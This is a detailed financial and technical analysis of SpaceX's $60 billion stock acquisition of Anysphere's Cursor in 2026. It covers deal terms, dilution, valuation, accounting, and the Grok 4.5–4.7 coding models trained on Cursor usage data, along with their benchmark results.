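Before the closing, SpaceX's existing shareholders carried the risk of a fall in its share price. To pay $60 billion in stock, SpaceX would have to issue 300 million shares at $200 each, or 480 million at $125. A lower price would therefore reduce the value of the existing shareholders' shares and also give Anysphere's holders a larger part of the company.

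An investor with 1% of Anysphere could expect $600 million worth of SpaceX stock, whether that meant 3 million shares at $200 or 4.8 million at $125. The number of shares became final at closing. If the investor received 4.8 million shares at $125 and the price then fell to $100, the stake would be worth $480 million, and SpaceX would owe nothing more.

Merging companies can also fix the number of shares when they sign. If SpaceX had promised 300 million shares in June, based on a price of $200, they would have been worth about $39 billion at the price used in August. The fixed dollar value saved Anysphere's holders the difference of about $21 billion.

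SpaceX's formula had no collar, which some agreements use to limit the risk by setting a minimum and maximum number of shares the buyer can issue. If its stock had fallen to $60, SpaceX would have owed a billion shares, or 7.6% of the number outstanding in July.

### SpaceX's share price from June to November

SpaceX's stock first traded at $150 on 12 June, above the IPO price of $135, and closed that day at $160.95, according to MarketBeat's *SpaceX (SPCX) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026). By the end of the second session it had reached $192.50, which PitchBook (2026) said was above its own valuation range.

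SpaceX's stock rose when it announced the deal, although a buyer's stock often falls when it announces a large purchase with new shares. SpaceX shares traded at about $201 before the market opened on 16 June (Barchart, 2026) and were 11.8% above the previous close by noon (Capital Brief, 2026). Investors may have liked the deal, but the stock had risen by almost a fifth the day before without any such announcement, so it is hard to separate the reaction to the deal from excitement about the listing.

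SpaceX's share price peaked at $225.64 in mid-June and then fell by more than half in about six weeks. Google Finance (2026) gives a low of $104.83, and XTB (2026), a broker, dates the low to late July. The table shows how many shares SpaceX would have owed at different prices before the closing.

| Date | SpaceX share price | Shares needed for $60 billion | Compared with 13.18 billion outstanding |
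|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June, close | $160.95 | 373 million | 2.8% |
| Mid-June, high | $225.64 | 266 million | 2.0% |
| Late July, low | $104.83 | 572 million | 4.3% |
| 4 August, close | $125.33 | 479 million | 3.6% |
| 5–13 August, weighted average | About $129 | 465 million | 3.5% |

Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) attributed the stock's swings to investors who were both excited and nervous about heavy AI spending and did not know how to value SpaceX. It reported that the company had lost more than $1 trillion in market value since the peak.

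Investors also expected heavy selling. SpaceX's employees and early investors had agreed not to sell their shares for a period after the IPO, known as a lock-up. It ended in stages, which lawyers told Fortune (2026) was meant to keep billions of shares from reaching the market at once. Condon (2026) reported on 5 August, in *SpaceX races toward Musk’s $1 trillion dream*, that insiders could start selling. A lock-up can depress the price before it ends, because investors who expect more shares on the market have a reason to sell early.

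SpaceX's stock fell 54% from its high to its low, and the Cursor purchase can explain only a little of that fall. Even if investors had considered Anysphere worthless, giving away $60 billion of stock would have reduced the value of each existing share by about 3% at June prices.

On 4 August the stock rose more than 9% to $125.33, while the Nasdaq 100 gained 3.2%. SpaceX then published its first results as a listed company. Revenue had nearly doubled from a year earlier to $7.8 billion and beat analysts' forecasts by 14.6%, according to *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026). But capital spending for the quarter was $18.4 billion, more than twice revenue, and the stock fell to about $116 in evening trading.

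Reports differ on how far the stock fell after that. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) put the drop at 11%. Patra and Kapadia put it at 14%, blamed the heavy spending on AI, and noted that the stock soon recovered.

This drop mattered for the merger because the seven trading days began the morning after the results. The merger closed on Friday 14 August, so the period ran from 5 to 13 August. The closing figures imply an average price of about $129, so the stock must have closed well above that on some of the later days. If the recovery had taken two weeks longer, SpaceX would have owed tens of millions more shares.

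After the closing, the former Anysphere holders bore the risk of changes in SpaceX's share price. The stock traded at $156.76 on 13 October, about 21% above the average price used in the merger. By 30 November it had fallen to $137.92, still about 7% above that average.

EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026) reported that SpaceX's share price fell 2.2% between 10 and 12 November and highlighted the company's spending. SpaceX earned $4.4 billion in the third quarter, but its capital spending exceeded its $14.6 billion revenue by $5 billion. A 2.2% fall is too small to attribute to any one cause.

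### What SpaceX issued at the closing

Each Anysphere share became 9.7142 SpaceX shares. The table uses the share counts from SpaceX's closing filing, as Nordqvist reported them, and values each share at the implied average price of about $129.

| What Anysphere's holders had | SpaceX shares | Value | When SpaceX issues them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and preferred shares | 389,289,254 | $50.3 billion | At the closing |
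| Vested restricted stock units | 1,752,426 | $0.2 billion | At the closing, less shares withheld for tax |
| Unvested restricted stock units | About 29.1 million | $3.8 billion | As employees earn them |
| Options | About 44.4 million | $5.7 billion, before exercise prices | When employees exercise them |
| Total | About 464.5 million | $60 billion | |

SpaceX therefore handed over about $50.5 billion in stock in August and owed Anysphere's employees up to $9.5 billion more. News reports saying it issued $60 billion in shares overstate the August amount.

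The 391 million shares for stock and vested units equal 3.0% of the 13.18 billion that SpaceX had outstanding on 28 July, or 3.5% if employees eventually receive all the shares under their awards. Once the new shares are included in the total, the new holders' stake is 2.9%, or 3.4% with all the awards.

An investor who owned 1% of SpaceX before the merger owned about 0.97% afterwards and, through SpaceX, the same percentage of Anysphere. Morningstar called the dilution sizable, though the IPO had added 639 million shares two months earlier. The value of Anysphere is much harder to judge than that of the cash SpaceX received for the IPO shares.

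The new holders have an even smaller share of the votes. In October, Google Finance listed 8.09 billion SpaceX shares, but the $2.13 trillion market value it gave for the company implies about 13.6 billion. The lower number is probably the Class A shares alone. That would leave about 5.5 billion Class B shares with ten votes each, so the 391 million new shares would carry only about 0.6% of the votes.

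#### What the investors received

The merger agreement lists how many preferred shares Anysphere had sold in each funding round. These counts and the amounts raised give a rough idea of the return for each round's investors, assuming all the shares in a round went to investors who paid for them in that round.

| Round | Anysphere shares | Approximate price paid | SpaceX shares received | Value at the closing |
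|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2024 | 5.09 million | $12 | 49.4 million | $6.4 billion |
| Series B, around December 2024 | 1.53 million | $69 | 14.8 million | $1.9 billion |
| Series C, June 2025 | 3.85 million | $234 | 37.4 million | $4.8 billion |
| Series D, November 2025 | 3.71 million | $621 | 36.0 million | $4.6 billion |

Each Anysphere share was worth about $1,255 in SpaceX stock at the closing. The Series D investors roughly doubled their money in nine months, while the Series A investors made about 106 times theirs in two years. SpaceX's stock would have to fall by more than 50% before the Series D investors lost money, which helps explain why Anysphere's investors could accept shares instead of cash.

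#### What happened to employees' awards

SpaceX converted unvested units and options at the same ratio as the shares and kept their vesting schedules. An employee with 100 unvested units received 972 SpaceX units, rounded up as the agreement required.

For options, SpaceX multiplied the number of shares by the ratio and divided the exercise price by it. For example, an engineer with an option to buy 1,000 Anysphere shares at $200 each could now buy 9,714 SpaceX shares at $20.59 each. Exercising the whole option would still cost about $200,000, and the SpaceX shares were worth about $1.25 million at the closing, the same as the 1,000 Anysphere shares.

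Ordinary shareholders received cash instead of fractional SpaceX shares. A holder of 100 Anysphere shares was entitled to 971.42 SpaceX shares and got 971, plus about $54 for the remaining fraction. The cash came from a financial institution, which sold the leftover fractions together and passed on the proceeds.

Anysphere's holders also paid for some of the incentives that kept its staff. At the exchange ratio, the units at the closing correspond to about 3.2 million Anysphere shares, up from 1.8 million in April, so the company probably granted about 1.4 million new units in between, worth some $1.7 billion. Because the total price stayed at $60 billion, the new units cost SpaceX nothing extra and made every other Anysphere share worth slightly less. This is partly why each share brought $1,255 in August instead of the $1,275 that the April count would have given.

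### Competition review and other conditions

American companies must report large mergers to the federal competition authorities under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act and then usually wait 30 days. If the authorities have serious concerns, they ask for more documents, which can delay a merger by many months. SpaceX and Anysphere had 20 business days from the signing to file. They also needed clearance in other countries, listed in a schedule that SpaceX did not publish.

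The merger closed 59 days after the signing. Crowdfund Insider reported that the clearances came on schedule, and SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026) announced on 13 August that the regulatory steps were complete. That was hardly enough time for an in-depth American review, so the authorities probably let the waiting period expire or ended it early.

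SpaceX and Anysphere competed in coding tools, but the first version of Grok Build was only a month old when they signed, and Cursor faced much larger competitors in Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A regulator might have worried more that SpaceX both competed with Anthropic and rented chips to it, but buying Cursor did not give SpaceX any more chips to withhold.

The agreement allowed much more time for the merger to close. Either company could have ended the agreement if the merger had not closed by 13 March 2027, but they could extend this deadline to 9 September 2027 for competition reviews. If the deal had been blocked, SpaceX would have had to pay the $4 billion fee in cash. The contract labelled 85% of that fee as payment for services, as in the April option.

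The other conditions were mostly routine. The merger could close only if no court had prohibited it, Nasdaq had approved the new shares for listing, and both companies had kept their promises. Before closing, Anysphere could not hire anyone on a base salary above $500,000 without SpaceX's consent, or dismiss anyone who earned more than $300,000. SpaceX agreed not to pay dividends.

Each side could also refuse to close if the other's business had suffered a "material adverse effect", roughly a serious and lasting setback. The definition excluded changes in the share price, so Anysphere could not use a fall in SpaceX's stock as grounds to refuse. This exclusion was fair because the formula already compensated Anysphere's holders for such a fall.

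Under a more important exclusion, SpaceX could not withdraw over damage that the deal itself caused to Anysphere's relations with customers, suppliers or "business or model partners". If Anthropic or OpenAI had stopped supplying Cursor in July because SpaceX was buying it, SpaceX would most likely still have had to complete the purchase at the full $60 billion. SpaceX and Anysphere evidently saw this danger before OpenAI announced its withdrawal in August.

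### Limits on selling the new shares

The 391 million new shares equal a little over four days of trading in SpaceX's stock at October's average volume. If all the holders had tried to sell in August, they could have pushed down the price.

SpaceX issued the shares privately, without registering them for sale to the public. Under American securities law, holders of such shares usually have to wait six months before selling them on the stock market, which in this case would be until mid-February 2027. They can sell sooner if the company registers the shares for resale. The merger agreement mentions a resale registration statement in passing but sets no date for one.

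To exchange their shares, Anysphere's shareholders also had to sign a form accepting a separate lock-up. SpaceX could not remove the sales restriction from the shares until the lock-up ended. SpaceX did not include the form or the length of the lock-up in the published agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how many former Anysphere holders were free to sell when the stock reached $156.76 in October.

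Under different rules for employees' awards, SpaceX promised to register the shares behind the converted units and options soon after the closing, so staff could sell those shares more easily once they had earned them.

Some employees who already owned Anysphere shares signed Revest Agreements, which required them to earn part of their stake again. Benzinga described these as a common way to keep important staff by tying their shares to continued work. Suppose a founder owned shares worth $1 billion and agreed to re-earn half of them over four years. If he left after one year, he would lose shares worth $375 million. SpaceX did not publish the real amounts or periods. The people who signed must wait longest to sell, so they are the most exposed to SpaceX's share price.

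## Was Cursor worth $60 billion?

In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to pay about 20 times Cursor's annualised revenue. Investors were paying similar multiples for other fast-growing AI companies, but Cursor kept far less of each dollar of sales than most software companies do. Its revenue has since grown, so the price is now about 13 times annualised revenue. The price will look reasonable if SpaceX can make Cursor clearly profitable, but it has not yet shown that it can.

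### One price, several revenue figures

Investors often judge a young company's price by dividing it by yearly revenue, because the company has little or no profit to go by. A company that costs $100 million and has yearly revenue of $10 million sells for a multiple of 10. Cursor's revenue grew so fast, and news reports gave so many different figures for it, that $60 billion can look expensive or fairly cheap depending on which figure is used.

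| Date | Price or valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, Series C | $9.9 billion | $500 million | 20 |
| November 2025, Series D | $29.3 billion | Just over $1 billion | 29 |
| April 2026, abandoned funding round | $50 billion | $2 billion | 25 |
| April 2026, SpaceX's option | $60 billion | $2 billion | 30 |
| June 2026, business customers only | $60 billion | $2.6 billion | 23 |
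| June 2026, all customers | $60 billion | About $3 billion | 20 |
| Sacra's estimate for May 2026 | $60 billion | $4 billion | 15 |

The multiple of 30 is the right one for judging the price the companies fixed in April, while 20 is better for judging SpaceX's decision to go ahead in June. Nordqvist calculated the multiple of 23 from business revenue alone, but SpaceX was also buying the individual subscriptions. The multiple of 15 is based on Sacra's estimate in *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch*, which is probably too high.

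Two adjustments make the June price look a little better. SpaceX also acquired Anysphere's cash, which stood at $2.7 billion at the end of January. Subtracting that cash from the price lowers the multiple from 20 to 19 times revenue. Buying Anysphere also spared SpaceX $10 billion in fees, so the purchase cost it only $50 billion more than not buying, or about 17 times revenue.

### What buyers paid for other companies

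Anthropic raised money in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, about 27 times its annualised revenue of $14 billion. Investors were ready to pay a similar multiple, 25 times revenue, for Anysphere in April. SpaceX's option price was a slightly higher multiple than both, as one would expect for control of a whole company.

SpaceX had paid far more for xAI in February, a price Granda put at $250 billion. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, so the price was about 78 times revenue. That multiple is a poor benchmark because Musk controlled both companies and no outside buyer tested the price.

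Buyers in large software deals in 2025 agreed or offered to pay a wider range of revenue multiples. In March Google agreed to buy Wiz, a cloud-security company, for $32 billion, or about 46 times its annualised revenue of roughly $700 million. In July Palo Alto Networks offered about $25 billion for CyberArk, another security company, or 25 times its 2024 revenue. In December IBM agreed to buy Confluent, whose software moves data between systems, for $11 billion, or about 11 times its 2024 revenue. None of the three was growing nearly as fast as Cursor, whose annualised revenue tripled between November 2025 and May 2026.

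The Cursor deal was much bigger than any of these. Simply Wall St's *SpaceX (SPCX) Takes Over A $60 Billion Coding Startup* (2026) ranked it the second-largest purchase of a venture-backed company on record.

Revenue multiples, however, make Cursor look cheaper than it was because they ignore the cost of earning the revenue. A buyer that pays 20 times revenue for a software company with a typical gross margin of 75% pays about 27 times gross profit. Anysphere had only recently begun to make a gross profit. If its margin was 10%, $60 billion was 200 times its gross profit in June. If SpaceX could raise the margin to 40%, that multiple would fall to 50 on the same revenue. Whether Cursor was worth the price therefore depends more on its margin than on whether its revenue was $2.6 billion or $3 billion.

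### Two sceptical analysts

Granda's April note for PitchBook is often sceptical of the deal, though the revenue multiple is not his main concern. He called 30 times revenue "rich but not irrational" for a coding tool that was winning large customers. He treated the $10 billion difference between SpaceX's price and the valuation in the planned funding round as a premium for making sure the joint model training succeeded.

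He objected mainly to SpaceX's spending on AI as a whole. By his count, xAI had spent $13 billion on chips and data centres in 2025, and SpaceX had then used about $17.5 billion to pay off xAI's debts. He saw no clear way for xAI to catch up with the leading laboratories. He thought investors should ask how much more money it would need, and whether SpaceX should spend that money on Starship and Starlink instead.

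SpaceX's third-quarter results are only a partial answer to him. Gerut reported that the company made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, compared with a loss of $143 million in the second quarter. But much of the AI segment's growth came from renting chips to Anthropic and Google. That is good business and makes SpaceX less likely to run short of money, but it doesn't show that SpaceX's own models have caught up.

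Granda also saw a risk that customers would leave if SpaceX pushed them towards Grok. A multiple based on past revenue would then be misleading.

Morningstar had a different complaint, that the shares SpaceX was paying with were overpriced. It valued them at $62 each in June, when they traded at around $200. It thought investors were pricing the shares as if all of SpaceX's projects would succeed, including quickly reusable Starships and profitable data centres in orbit.

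Morningstar nevertheless called the purchase "more or less value-neutral", and those two opinions together imply a low value for Cursor. At $200 a share, SpaceX would have issued 300 million shares. If each was really worth $62, SpaceX was giving up $18.6 billion. A swap is neutral only if both sides give up about the same value, so Cursor would have been worth about $19 billion to SpaceX's shareholders, less than a third of the official price. Morningstar did not publish such a figure, and its model surely includes more than this calculation.

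### Were SpaceX's shares a cheap way to pay?

Some investors saw SpaceX's high share price as an advantage, according to *SpaceX's soaring stock makes acquisitions cheaper* (Stan, 2026). The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman considered the company's ability to pay for acquisitions with its highly valued stock a core part of its worth. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had also filed for IPOs, wanted the same advantage.

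SpaceX's valuation was a much higher multiple of revenue than Cursor's. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported revenue of $18.67 billion for 2025. At the time, SpaceX hoped for a valuation of $1.75 trillion, which would be 94 times revenue. It was offering shares at around this multiple to buy a company priced at 20 to 30 times revenue.

The exchange still looks favourable to SpaceX with later figures. Anysphere's holders and employees will own about 3.4% of SpaceX if they receive all their awards. Cursor provides about 7.6% of the combined company's revenue, based on the third quarter and a full year at Cursor's recent rate. Revenue is a generous measure for Cursor, since Starlink makes large profits and Cursor probably doesn't.

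SpaceX paid 464.5 million shares and awards, which were worth the full $60 billion if August's average market price of about $129 was right, or about $29 billion if Morningstar's $62 was right. The table shows how the deal would then affect existing SpaceX shareholders, for three possible values of Cursor. It uses the 13.18 billion shares outstanding in July and counts every award as a full share.

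| What Cursor is really worth | Value of one SpaceX share before the deal | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $62.00 | $60.99 |
| $29 billion | $62.00 | About $62.00 |
| $60 billion | $62.00 | $64.29 |

So the reply to Morningstar holds for SpaceX's existing shareholders, as long as Cursor is worth more than $29 billion. It also holds for people who bought in June, but gaining $2 a share from the Cursor deal makes little difference to someone who paid $200 for a share worth $62.

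If SpaceX's shares were worth $62, Anysphere's shareholders sold their company for $29 billion, almost exactly what investors had valued it at in November 2025. They would have received no premium for giving up control or for most of a year's growth. They could avoid this only by selling their new shares while the price was still high, which the resale restrictions made difficult.

Another weakness of the argument is that overvalued shares are just as useful for buying anything else. If investors will pay $60 billion for shares worth $29 billion, SpaceX could sell them the shares and be $31 billion better off. If it swaps the shares for a company worth $29 billion, it gains nothing. A high share price can make a poor purchase less harmful, but it is not a reason to prefer that purchase. In practice, though, SpaceX could hardly have sold another $60 billion of stock so soon after its IPO without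 pushing the price down. It also could not easily have paid from its own funds, because it needed them for data centres. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter lists $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September.

The other weakness is that Stan was writing near the peak, while SpaceX paid at the lower August price. On Morningstar's valuation, SpaceX gave up about $29 billion of real value in August for a company that had justified a price of only about $19 billion in June. Cursor's growth in the meantime may have made up some of the difference.

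### Why the accounts show $42.5 billion and $23.4 billion

Ehsan (2026) reports in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that SpaceX's accounts divide the cost of Anysphere into a purchase price of $42.5 billion and $23.4 billion of equity awards tied to employees' future work. The total is $65.9 billion, $5.9 billion more than the agreed $60 billion.

American accounting rules separate what a buyer pays for a company from what it pays people to keep working there. Suppose a founder has to re-earn half of a $1 billion stake under a Revest Agreement. The merger agreement includes the whole $1 billion in the price, but the buyer's accounts record half of it as pay, because the founder loses that half if he leaves.

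The Revest Agreements are probably why the accounts record a purchase price of only $42.5 billion. The shares and vested units that SpaceX handed over in August were worth about $50.5 billion at the average price used in the merger, so at least $8 billion of what Anysphere's owners received must have been classed as something other than purchase price.

Ehsan does not say why the total is more than $60 billion, but the share price could account for most or all of the difference. Accountants value the shares at their price on the day the buyer takes control, not at the seven-day average in the merger agreement. A total of $65.9 billion works out to about $142 for each of the 464.5 million shares and awards, compared with $129 under the agreement. SpaceX's stock was recovering in those weeks, so a price near $142 on 14 August is plausible. New awards may account for any remainder, since SpaceX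 had planned special incentives to keep Anysphere's staff.

Most of the $23.4 billion is already part of the $60 billion price, so adding the two would count it twice. Ehsan's summary says that SpaceX paid $42.5 billion and "then added" the awards, and warns of years of further dilution. The pay expense will last for years, but the dilution still to come is smaller than $23.4 billion suggests. SpaceX has already issued the shares under the Revest Agreements, which may account for much of the sum.

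### Goodwill and later profits

SpaceX expected to record most of the price on its balance sheet as goodwill, which is what remains after subtracting the value of everything it could list separately. Goodwill covers the workforce, expected growth and the benefits of combining two businesses.

Anysphere's assets exceeded its debts by about $2.55 billion at the end of January. If SpaceX valued Anysphere's technology, customer contracts and brand at another $10 billion, a figure used only for illustration, goodwill would be about $30 billion, ignoring taxes.

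These categories affect later profits differently. A company spreads the cost of technology and customer contracts over their useful lives. Over ten years, $10 billion of them would reduce yearly profit by $1 billion. Goodwill stays on the balance sheet at its original value unless the business loses enough value to require a write-down. SpaceX must check for this at least once a year.

A write-down would be strong evidence that SpaceX had overpaid. The lack of one would prove little, because companies test goodwill for a whole reporting unit, which can be much larger than the business they bought. If SpaceX tests Cursor together with Grok and its data centres, a profitable lease to Anthropic could hide a fall in Cursor's value.

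The renaming in November may have a small accounting cost. If SpaceX assigned a value to the Cursor name in August, it would have to write off most of that value quickly, because it stopped using the name as its main brand less than four months later.

### How the awards will reduce profits

SpaceX has to record the $23.4 billion as an expense while the employees earn it. If they earn it evenly over four years, a common period at technology companies, the cost would be $5.85 billion a year, or almost $1.5 billion a quarter. That is about half of SpaceX's operating profit in the third quarter and more than Cursor's revenue at its recent rate.

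SpaceX owned Anysphere for 48 days of the third quarter, so that quarter already included part of this expense, which would be about $770 million on the four-year assumption. The fourth quarter would include almost twice as much. When awards vest in stages, companies can also record more of the cost in the early years, so the first year's expense could be higher than the average.

None of this uses cash, because SpaceX pays with shares. If an employee leaves early, SpaceX keeps the unearned shares and reverses the related expense. Departures would therefore lower the cost of the deal, but SpaceX wouldn't welcome them, since it bought Anysphere largely for its staff.

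Existing shareholders paid for Cursor when SpaceX gave away part of their company, so ordinary profit is a fairer measure of the deal than "adjusted" profit. Some investors will still ignore the expense because no money leaves the company. Many technology companies encourage this by publishing an adjusted profit that leaves out pay in shares and often the yearly cost of acquired technology. Goodwill doesn't reduce profit in ordinary years either, so adjusted profit would include all of Cursor's revenue but almost none of the $60 billion cost.

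### The first seven weeks

According to Ehsan, Cursor brought in $608 million between 14 August and 30 September. That is $12.7 million a day, or about $4.6 billion a year. At that rate, the $60 billion price is about 13 times annual revenue.

The figure is good news for SpaceX. It is about 54% above the $3 billion rate of May, so Cursor kept growing almost as fast as in the spring. Anysphere had expected to pass $6 billion by the end of 2026, which would require another 30% growth from $4.6 billion in less than four months. If Sacra's figure of $4 billion for May were right, growth would have slowed sharply over the summer. The new figure fits Bloomberg's lower number better, but it doesn't prove which was right.

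Cursor was still a small part of SpaceX, providing 8% of the AI segment's revenue in the quarter and 4% of the company's. The segment's revenue rose by $5 billion from the second quarter, and Cursor accounted for only an eighth of the increase. Ehsan pointed out that the segment's 830% growth from a year earlier included Cursor's sales and so overstated how fast the older businesses were growing. Without Cursor, the growth would have been about 755%. The segment also beat analysts' forecasts by $1.1 billion, more than Cursor contributed.

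Seven weeks is a short period for estimating a year's revenue. Some of Cursor's revenue depends on usage, which can fall during holidays and jump when a popular model comes out. A daily average also hides any growth within the period, so the rate at the end of September may have been higher than $4.6 billion. All of these sales came before OpenAI's planned withdrawal of its models and the change of name, so they don't reflect customers' reactions to either.

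Part of the $608 million went to Anthropic and Cursor's other model suppliers. Neither Gerut nor Ehsan gives a profit or loss for Cursor, and according to Nordqvist, SpaceX's filing at the closing didn't either. Cursor very probably made a loss in those seven weeks once its share of the awards is counted. Even if it had kept a quarter of its revenue after direct costs, it would have had only about $150 million left for salaries, offices and marketing. The awards alone would have cost about five times that on the four-year assumption.

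### What Cursor would have to earn

A large, established company might be worth 25 times its yearly profit. By that standard, Cursor would need a yearly profit of $2.4 billion to be worth $60 billion today. It earns less than that, so SpaceX's shareholders have to wait for its profit to grow, and they should expect a return for waiting. If they want 10% a year for five years, Cursor must be worth about $97 billion by 2031, which would require a yearly profit of about $3.9 billion.

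The revenue needed for that depends on Cursor's profit margin. If a fifth of its revenue becomes profit, as at many successful software companies, it would need about $19 billion in revenue, or growth of 33% a year for five years from its recent rate. If only a tenth becomes profit, it would need about $39 billion and growth of 53% a year. Cursor has grown by more than that in a few months, so the lower target is well within reach if the market for coding agents keeps expanding. Few companies maintain the higher rate for five years, and Cursor would have to do it while competing with Anthropic and OpenAI.

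These targets treat Cursor as a separate business. They would be lower if Cursor also helped SpaceX sell Grok or improve its models, which was much of the reason for the deal. But Nordqvist noted that neither SpaceX's closing filing nor Cursor's announcement forecast any savings or extra sales.

Replacing competitors' models with SpaceX's own could make the biggest difference. At $4.6 billion of annual revenue, Cursor would gain $460 million a year for every additional 10 cents it keeps from each dollar of sales.

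## What models have SpaceX and Cursor trained together, and on whose data?

SpaceX's AI unit and Cursor released three models together in 2026: Grok 4.5 in July, Grok 4.6 in August and Grok 4.7 in September. They trained at least the first two partly on anonymised records of programmers using Cursor. Under Cursor's terms, those records could come only from customers who had Privacy Mode off. The models scored below Anthropic's best on most coding tests, but they cost less than half as much as OpenAI's. Most of the improvement probably came from larger models and longer training, and less of it from Cursor's data.

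### From a request to a training signal

Cursor's records include the corrections that public code leaves out, and Sacra's *Cursor provides xAI developer edit dataset* points out that they also show the project around each change.

Suppose a programmer asks Cursor to add a feature that lets customers reset their passwords by email. The agent changes three files and runs the project's 40 tests, and one fails. It fixes the fault, all 40 tests pass, and she accepts the change. Half an hour later she notices that the new code writes every customer's email address to a log file. She replaces six lines with two of her own.

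Cursor can record all of this, including the late correction. After removing names and passwords, a laboratory can use the record in several ways:

- **Prediction.** The model reads the session as text and learns to predict each next step, such as which file to open after a certain error. Nobody has to judge whether the work was good.
- **Preference.** The six deleted lines and the two new ones form a pair, a worse version and a better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give the better version a higher score. In the usual formula, the chance that a programmer prefers version A to version B is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)), where a and b are the two scores. With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match what programmers really chose.
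- **Practice.** The laboratory restores the project to its state before the request and has the model try the task eight times. If two attempts pass the tests, the average score is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above the average and the six failures 0.25 below it, so training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

These signals contain errors. The programmer accepted code with a privacy fault that all 40 tests missed, and only her later edit revealed it. Programmers also accept changes they haven't read, or delete good code because their plans have changed. Averaging over millions of sessions largely removes random mistakes, but not common bad habits.

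SpaceX has confirmed only that it used Cursor's records in a middle stage of training, after the model had learned from general text and before the final tuning. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes "supplemental training on anonymized Cursor workflow data" in a footnote, and the Grok 4.5 card has a similar footnote. Musk wrote in a post copied by Backlist that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into this stage and that more would follow.

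The data may have amounted to trillions of tokens of developer interactions, according to Handy AI in *Model Drop*. In a disclosure for the European market, SpaceX selected the highest range, "more than 10 trillion" tokens, for all of the model's training text.

### Grok 4.5

Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, five weeks before SpaceX took ownership of Cursor. It cost $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written, according to NeuronFeed's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 coding model with $2 per million token pricing*. At those list prices, a task of reading two million tokens and writing 40,000 costs $4.24. The same task costs $1.10 with Anysphere's own Composer 2.5 and $11.20 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

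Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", Axios reported, comparing it to Anthropic's Opus line. The scores in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) broadly support this. Grok 4.5 completed 83.3% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 78.9% for Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult repairs across several files, it scored 64.7%, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, beat it on both tests, with 84.3% and 80.4%.

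Some of the scores depended heavily on the version of the test. In the first version of DeepSWE, which gives agents long software tasks, each company's model ran in that company's own harness, and Grok 4.5 scored 62%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 55.8%. In version 1.1, the testers ran the models in the same simple harness, and Grok 4.5 fell to 53% while Opus 4.8 rose to 59%. The test itself also changed, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

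The result on SWE-Marathon, a test of projects that can take hours, held up even less well. In July SpaceX reported that Grok 4.5 had beaten every other leading model tested, scoring 29% to Opus 4.8's 26%. On the revised test a month later, Grok 4.5 scored 29.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 48.8%.

The engineer Osmani said it was the first Grok he would describe as "frontier-adjacent". He used it for fast, cheap work where mistakes mattered less, and wanted SpaceX to publish more about safety before he trusted the model further.

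### Grok 4.6

SpaceX and Cursor released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, two days before the sale closed. They built it from Grok 4.5 with a longer supplemental training stage and more reinforcement learning. It cost the same as Grok 4.5, and customers could pay double for a faster version, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*.

It scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent average of nine tests, five points more than Grok 4.5. tbreak (2026) reported that this put it level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. 9to5Mac noted that it trailed Fable 5 by one point.

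The index covers more than programming. The table gives the coding results, in per cent, from the Grok 4.6 model card. Outside organisations ran these tests, but SpaceX chose which ones to publish.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE (connecting systems, diagnosing failures) | 53.6 | 56.4 | 45.8 | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (code that a project's maintainers would accept) | 56.6 | 61.3 | 60.6 | 64.9 | 63.6 |
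| DeepSWE 1.1 | 54.0 | 65.9 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | 29.4 | 31.9 | 42.5 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 15.7 | 26.0 | 34.6 | 34.1 | 43.5 |

Grok 4.6 was behind both Anthropic models on all five tests, and the gap was widest on the longest projects. But it came first on CursorBench 3.2, scoring 70.8% at its highest effort setting against Fable 5's 70.5%. Cursor wrote that test and ran Grok in its own harness, so the result is a better guide to how Grok performs inside Cursor than elsewhere.

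### Grok 4.7

Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September and is the latest joint model. SpaceX and Cursor trained it on a new, larger base model, with longer reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. It costs the same as Grok 4.6. Cursor's *Présentation de Grok 4.7* gives these coding scores, also in per cent:

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 40.4 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
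| DeepSWE 1.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 57.9 |

The terminal score nearly doubled, but Fable 5.1 was still 20 points ahead. Part of the gain over Grok 4.6 may come from the effort settings, which gave the newer model more reasoning time. On every test except DeepSWE, Grok 4.7 ran at extra high effort and Grok 4.6 at high.

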